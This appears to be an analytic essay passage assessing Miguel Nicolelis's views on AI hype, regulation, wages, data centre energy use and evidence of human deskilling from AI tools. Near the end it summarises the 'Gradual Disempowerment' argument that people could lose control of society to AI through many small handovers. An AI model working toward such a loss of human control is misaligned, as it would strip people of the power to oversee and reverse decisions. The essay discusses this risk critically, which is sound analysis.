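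In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many people in such jobs own shares in their employer, and slower development could well make those shares worth less, so the letter is some evidence that many people close to the technology believe what they say about it. Nicolelis says that the owners and scientific directors privately know better. His only evidence is what he says one would learn by talking to them, and his definition of intelligence makes the claim hard to test, since an executive could accept that definition and still sincerely expect a superintelligence.

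The best case for suspicion is about the regulation that AI companies' leaders propose, more than about investment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. If every developer must pay for the same audits, a company with billions in revenue can afford them but a small rival may not be able to, so even a sincere warning can protect the business of whoever gives it.

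Other critics of hype describe somewhat different behaviour. A book chapter published by Fortune (2024) accuses big technology companies of exaggerating the quality of AI while downplaying the need to regulate it, and traces the habit of overpromising back to the 1950s and 1960s. Companies may ask for regulation at some times and resist it at others, or different companies may do each. But if both count as marketing, no behaviour could count against the theory.

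A company that tells governments its product is dangerous may also lose money if they believe it and restrict the product. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). It's unclear how much the company's own warnings had to do with this, and the damage was limited, since Anthropic still made a profit that quarter.

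### What a seller's motive can show

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is a real danger, then hears a warning from a company that would issue it whether or not the danger was real. The warning isn't evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 10%. It shouldn't drop to zero, because the company's interest in being believed doesn't affect what future machines can do.

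A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it has less to gain, which is why it matters that Hinton gave up his job. Suppose the danger has a 10% probability of being real, and an outside scientist would warn of it with a probability of 60% if it were real and 20% if it weren't. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. These numbers are invented, and a thousand scientists who have all read the same book don't provide a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

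There is one way a company's warning could be evidence against the danger. If companies talk about gods mainly when they have nothing else to sell, the talk is a sign of a weak product. Nicolelis seems to believe this, which is why his claims about customers matter so much to the argument. Anthropic's sales count against this view. With $17 billion of revenue in a quarter, the company has something else to sell, though it may still exaggerate.

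Sacks and Nicolelis may also have interests that influence their views, though that doesn't make either man wrong. Sacks is a technology investor, and Terra's interview with Nicolelis advertised an event at which he was about to speak.

His advice is most useful when applied to the claim that the future AI companies describe is inevitable. Investors like to hear it, and it discourages everyone else from objecting. Nicolelis told Terra that the claim was untrue during the Industrial Revolution and is even less true now, because there are alternatives. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear the technology far more than he thinks they should, but they must also think it can be slowed, since they asked a government to help do so.

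## Which dangers does he consider real, and how strong is the evidence?

Nicolelis thinks AI companies are discouraging people from wanting to avoid the future the companies describe. In June 2026 he said that they use ordinary people to spread "the myth" (translated) that everyone will have to use AI for everything, Brasil 247 reported. People who believe this would hand over work and decisions that they could have kept, and most of the dangers he takes seriously could follow from that. None of these dangers requires a machine that is more intelligent than a person.

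### Wages

In the interview that Setzer transcribes, Nicolelis described employers using AI to threaten workers with a 90% pay cut, but added that nobody could replace human work completely. So his claim is mainly about bargaining. If he's right, pay should fall in the jobs that language models can partly do, even where employers keep their staff.

In ordinary salaried jobs, this had hardly happened by the end of 2024. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. On average, AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. But collective agreements protect Danish workers unusually well, while more than a third of Brazilian workers have informal jobs, so the threat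 might work better in Brazil.

American payroll records show a different kind of harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Pay barely changed, so employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than cut existing workers' wages.

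Freelancers come closest to Nicolelis's scenario because they negotiate each job separately and clients can easily walk away. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2023) found that the monthly earnings of writers and editors on the online marketplace Upwork fell by about 5% after ChatGPT's release, far less than the 90% in Nicolelis's scenario.

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). Workers losing bargaining power could explain this, but so could profits growing quickly for other reasons, so the figure doesn't show how much AI has contributed. Nicolelis is right that some workers are being harmed, but he described a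 pay cut, and the clearest damage so far is to young people looking for a first job.

### Courts, governments and data centres

Nicolelis told Brasil 247 that AI companies want their products to become infrastructure that governments and individuals can't do without. He objected in particular to automated systems in justice and health care, and he blamed the business model and the ideology behind their rapid adoption more than the tools.

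Brazilian institutions share some of this worry. CTS-FGV (2025), the technology and society centre at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school, counts dependence on foreign cloud services and exposure to supply chain interruptions among the consequences of lacking digital sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to control the digital systems it relies on. The centre also insists that Brazil is not condemned to be a digital colony. Miguel, Valadares and colleagues (2026) address the same subject for the country's science ministry in *Soberania Digital no Brasil*.

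Such an interruption began two days after Nicolelis's interview appeared, when a US government decision forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks. A Brazilian court that had organised its work around one of them would have had no say in that decision. This supports his claim that dependence is risky, though it doesn't show how many public bodies are that dependent.

A government that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids this particular risk, but it still has to get the computers.

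He also warned of social surveillance. This is consistent with his low opinion of AI, because watching a population mostly requires software that recognises faces and sorts messages, and pattern recognition is the one ability he has always granted neural networks.

He objects to data centres partly because of who decides to build them and partly because of the water and electricity they use. According to Idec's *Contribuição sobre tecnologias relacionadas às mudanças climáticas*, a submission from a Brazilian consumer group, a planned TikTok data centre in Caucaia, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, would need about 5,040 megawatt-hours a day. Idec compares this to the use of 2.2 million people. That works out at 2.3 kilowatt-hours per person per day, roughly what a Brazilian uses at home, so the comparison seems to leave out factories, shops and offices. The centre would use about 0.3%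 of all the electricity Brazil consumes. A second project, in Eldorado do Sul, could reach 5,000 megawatts by 2033. Running constantly at that level, it would use electricity equal to about 8% of the country's present consumption, though developers often announce more capacity than they build.

Nicolelis asked Terra whether we have the right to finish off the planet to summarise a scientific paper faster. One summary does very little harm. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours, and at that rate the Caucaia centre's daily electricity supply would cover 21 billion requests. The burden comes from total use, and it falls mostly on the places that supply the power and water.

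### How heavy use might change the brain

The danger on which Nicolelis can speak as a neuroscientist is the one to human thinking. He explained the mechanism in a 2017 interview with Deutsche Telekom, and his other statements fill in the rest:

1. The brain constantly changes its own organisation in response to what it meets. In his September 2026 talk he said that everything it has contact with alters its microscopic structure.
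2. People who use digital devices heavily expose their brains to digital logic for much of the day, and the devices reward them for it.
3. The brain starts "acquiring the statistics of these systems" and, in some conditions, behaves like a copy of them.
4. Emotion, intuition and creativity suffer, and people come to behave more alike because the same technology guides their decisions.

Neuroscientists widely accept the first step. The third is much more speculative and easy to confuse with the simpler idea that people get worse at things they stop doing. Someone who always follows a satnav may forget how to find their way, but that doesn't mean their brain has begun to work like a satnav.

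### His own examples

In 2015 Nicolelis told Miles about London's taxi drivers, who must memorise the city's streets to get a licence. The research on them is good. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues (2000) scanned 16 drivers and found that the posterior hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, was larger than in other people. Katherine Woollett and Maguire (2011) then followed 79 trainees for several years. The region grew only in those who qualified, so the learning probably caused the growth.

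He added that drivers who rely on GPS won't experience such growth, which is a reasonable inference. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found worse spatial memory in those who had used GPS more. They retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in the heavier users. The result is consistent with what he expected, though 13 people is a very small sample. However, it is evidence about disuse and doesn't show a brain imitating a device.

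His next example is poorly supported. He said a study had found that the average attention span had fallen from 12 seconds in 2000 to eight, one second less than a goldfish's. The numbers appeared in a 2015 marketing report by Microsoft Canada, which took them from a website called Statistic Brain. When the BBC journalist Simon Maybin tried to trace them in 2017, the organisations the website listed as sources could find no record of the research. An average attention span is also hard to define, since people attend to a film for longer than to an advertisement. Gloria Mark, a psychologist who observes office workers, has measured something better defined, the time people spend on one screen before switching. It fell from about two and a half minutes in 2004 to about 47 seconds in recent years. That shows a change in habits, but people who switch often may still be able to concentrate when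 they need to.

According to Electronic Design, Nicolelis blamed "automation addiction" for 51 aviation accidents in five years in his 2017 *Wall Street Journal* essay, citing a 2011 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The figure is probably a count of "loss of control" accidents, in which a plane stalls or gets into a position from which the pilots can't recover. Ice and mechanical faults cause some of these, so automation can't have caused them all. A draft study for the agency, which the Associated Press described in August 2011, gives his claim more careful support. In more than 60% of the accidents it covered, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automated controls.

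In a later experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They struggled more with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This suggests that automation weakens mental skills more than manual ones, which supports Nicolelis's concern about thinking.

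### Doctors, essay writers and programmers

Researchers have begun to test the same worry in studies of recent AI tools. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. A drop of six percentage points in so short a time is alarming because these doctors were experienced.

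But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, so something else may have changed. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Examinations with AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI would probably have made up for more of it. Some deskilling is still plausible, though perhaps less than six points.

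The most publicized study was *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays over three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity as they wrote. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group had trouble quoting from the essay they had just produced, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

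This is much weaker than the failing memory Nicolelis described to Terra, though it sounds similar. He asked whether saving time was worth it if, six months later, you could never again store what you had just read. People have trouble remembering sentences they didn't compose, whoever composed them. And a person who takes the lift uses their leg muscles less on the way up, but that doesn't show that the muscles have wasted.

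A fourth session came closer to testing for a lasting effect. Eighteen people returned and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity when they wrote alone than people who had written alone all along. But only nine people made that switch, and they were doing the task unaided for the first time, while the others had practised it. Miloš Stanković and colleagues (2026) criticised the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results in a published comment. Kosmyna's team had itself asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT causes "brain rot".

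Randomised experiments on learning are more convincing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as an aid to mathematics practice among nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did far better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

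Nicolelis told Terra that Sweden and Finland have moved to take computers out of classrooms after noticing losses in vocabulary and abstract reasoning. A government's change of policy is poor evidence of what caused such losses, and the result from the Turkish students suggests that the design of the tool makes a large difference. If brains simply copied whatever digital system they used, a better tutor shouldn't have helped so much.

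### Do people come to think like machines?

None of these experiments measured whether anyone's thinking had become more digital. The nearest thing to evidence for Nicolelis's stronger claim may be a study of vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. People do seem to be absorbing a machine's word statistics. But they have always picked up words from what they read and hear, and a language model learned its own habits from human text.

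His prediction about diversity has better support. In 2015 he reasoned that computers "cannot view ambiguity" and always give the same answer to the same situation. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so their answers can vary. Still, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that when about 300 people wrote very short stories, those who received ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers liked more but that were more alike. The writers took suggestions from the same source, which is enough to explain the similarity without any change in their brains.

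The evidence supports a narrower warning than Nicolelis's. People who let a machine do a task can lose the skill or fail to acquire it, and their work can become more alike. It is unknown whether the loss is permanent, and pilots and doctors can presumably practise again. His idea that the brain itself becomes a kind of digital machine remains a hypothesis, and he has not shown how to test it.

### Do these dangers compete with existential risk?

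A loss of skill is usually a problem for a profession, but it could become one for the species if enough people lost enough skills. Nicolelis seems to have had this in mind when he warned in June 2026 that people might no longer know how to make their own future.

Some researchers who worry about existential risk have made a similar argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society by handing work and decisions to AI in many small steps, without any machine seizing power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a ruler who depends on soldiers has to worry that they'll refuse an order. If AI does the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken. Each step can look sensible,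 since a company that keeps slower and more expensive humans loses business to one that doesn't. By the time people object, they may have nothing left to bargain with, and if they could never recover control, the loss would be existential.

Nicolelis blames the "overlords" of AI, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition is enough to take power from people and that even the owners may end up without control. Kulveit and Douglas's argument also requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, which Nicolelis says is impossible. If he's right, workers will always have some power to strike. But his own warning about lost skills weakens this reassurance, because doctors who can no longer find growths without software are in a poor position to refuse it.

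Many critics think talk of distant catastrophe distracts from harms that are already happening. *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *I'm not against artificial intelligence*, a post on a forum where many readers worry about existential risk, also asks people to focus on problems that already affect their lives rather than scenarios that may never materialise. This could be true at least in the sense that a legislature has limited time, and a researcher who spends a year studying superintelligence doesn't spend it studying wages.

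Warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to distract the public from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. However, reading a headline is a small intervention, and the experiments didn't test whether such warnings affect how ministers divide their time or foundations their money, so the critics could still be right about those effects.

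The two sets of concerns sometimes justify the same policy. Requiring a hospital's doctors to do some colonoscopies without AI would protect patients if the software failed. It would also preserve the skills people would need if they ever wanted to take a decision back from the software.
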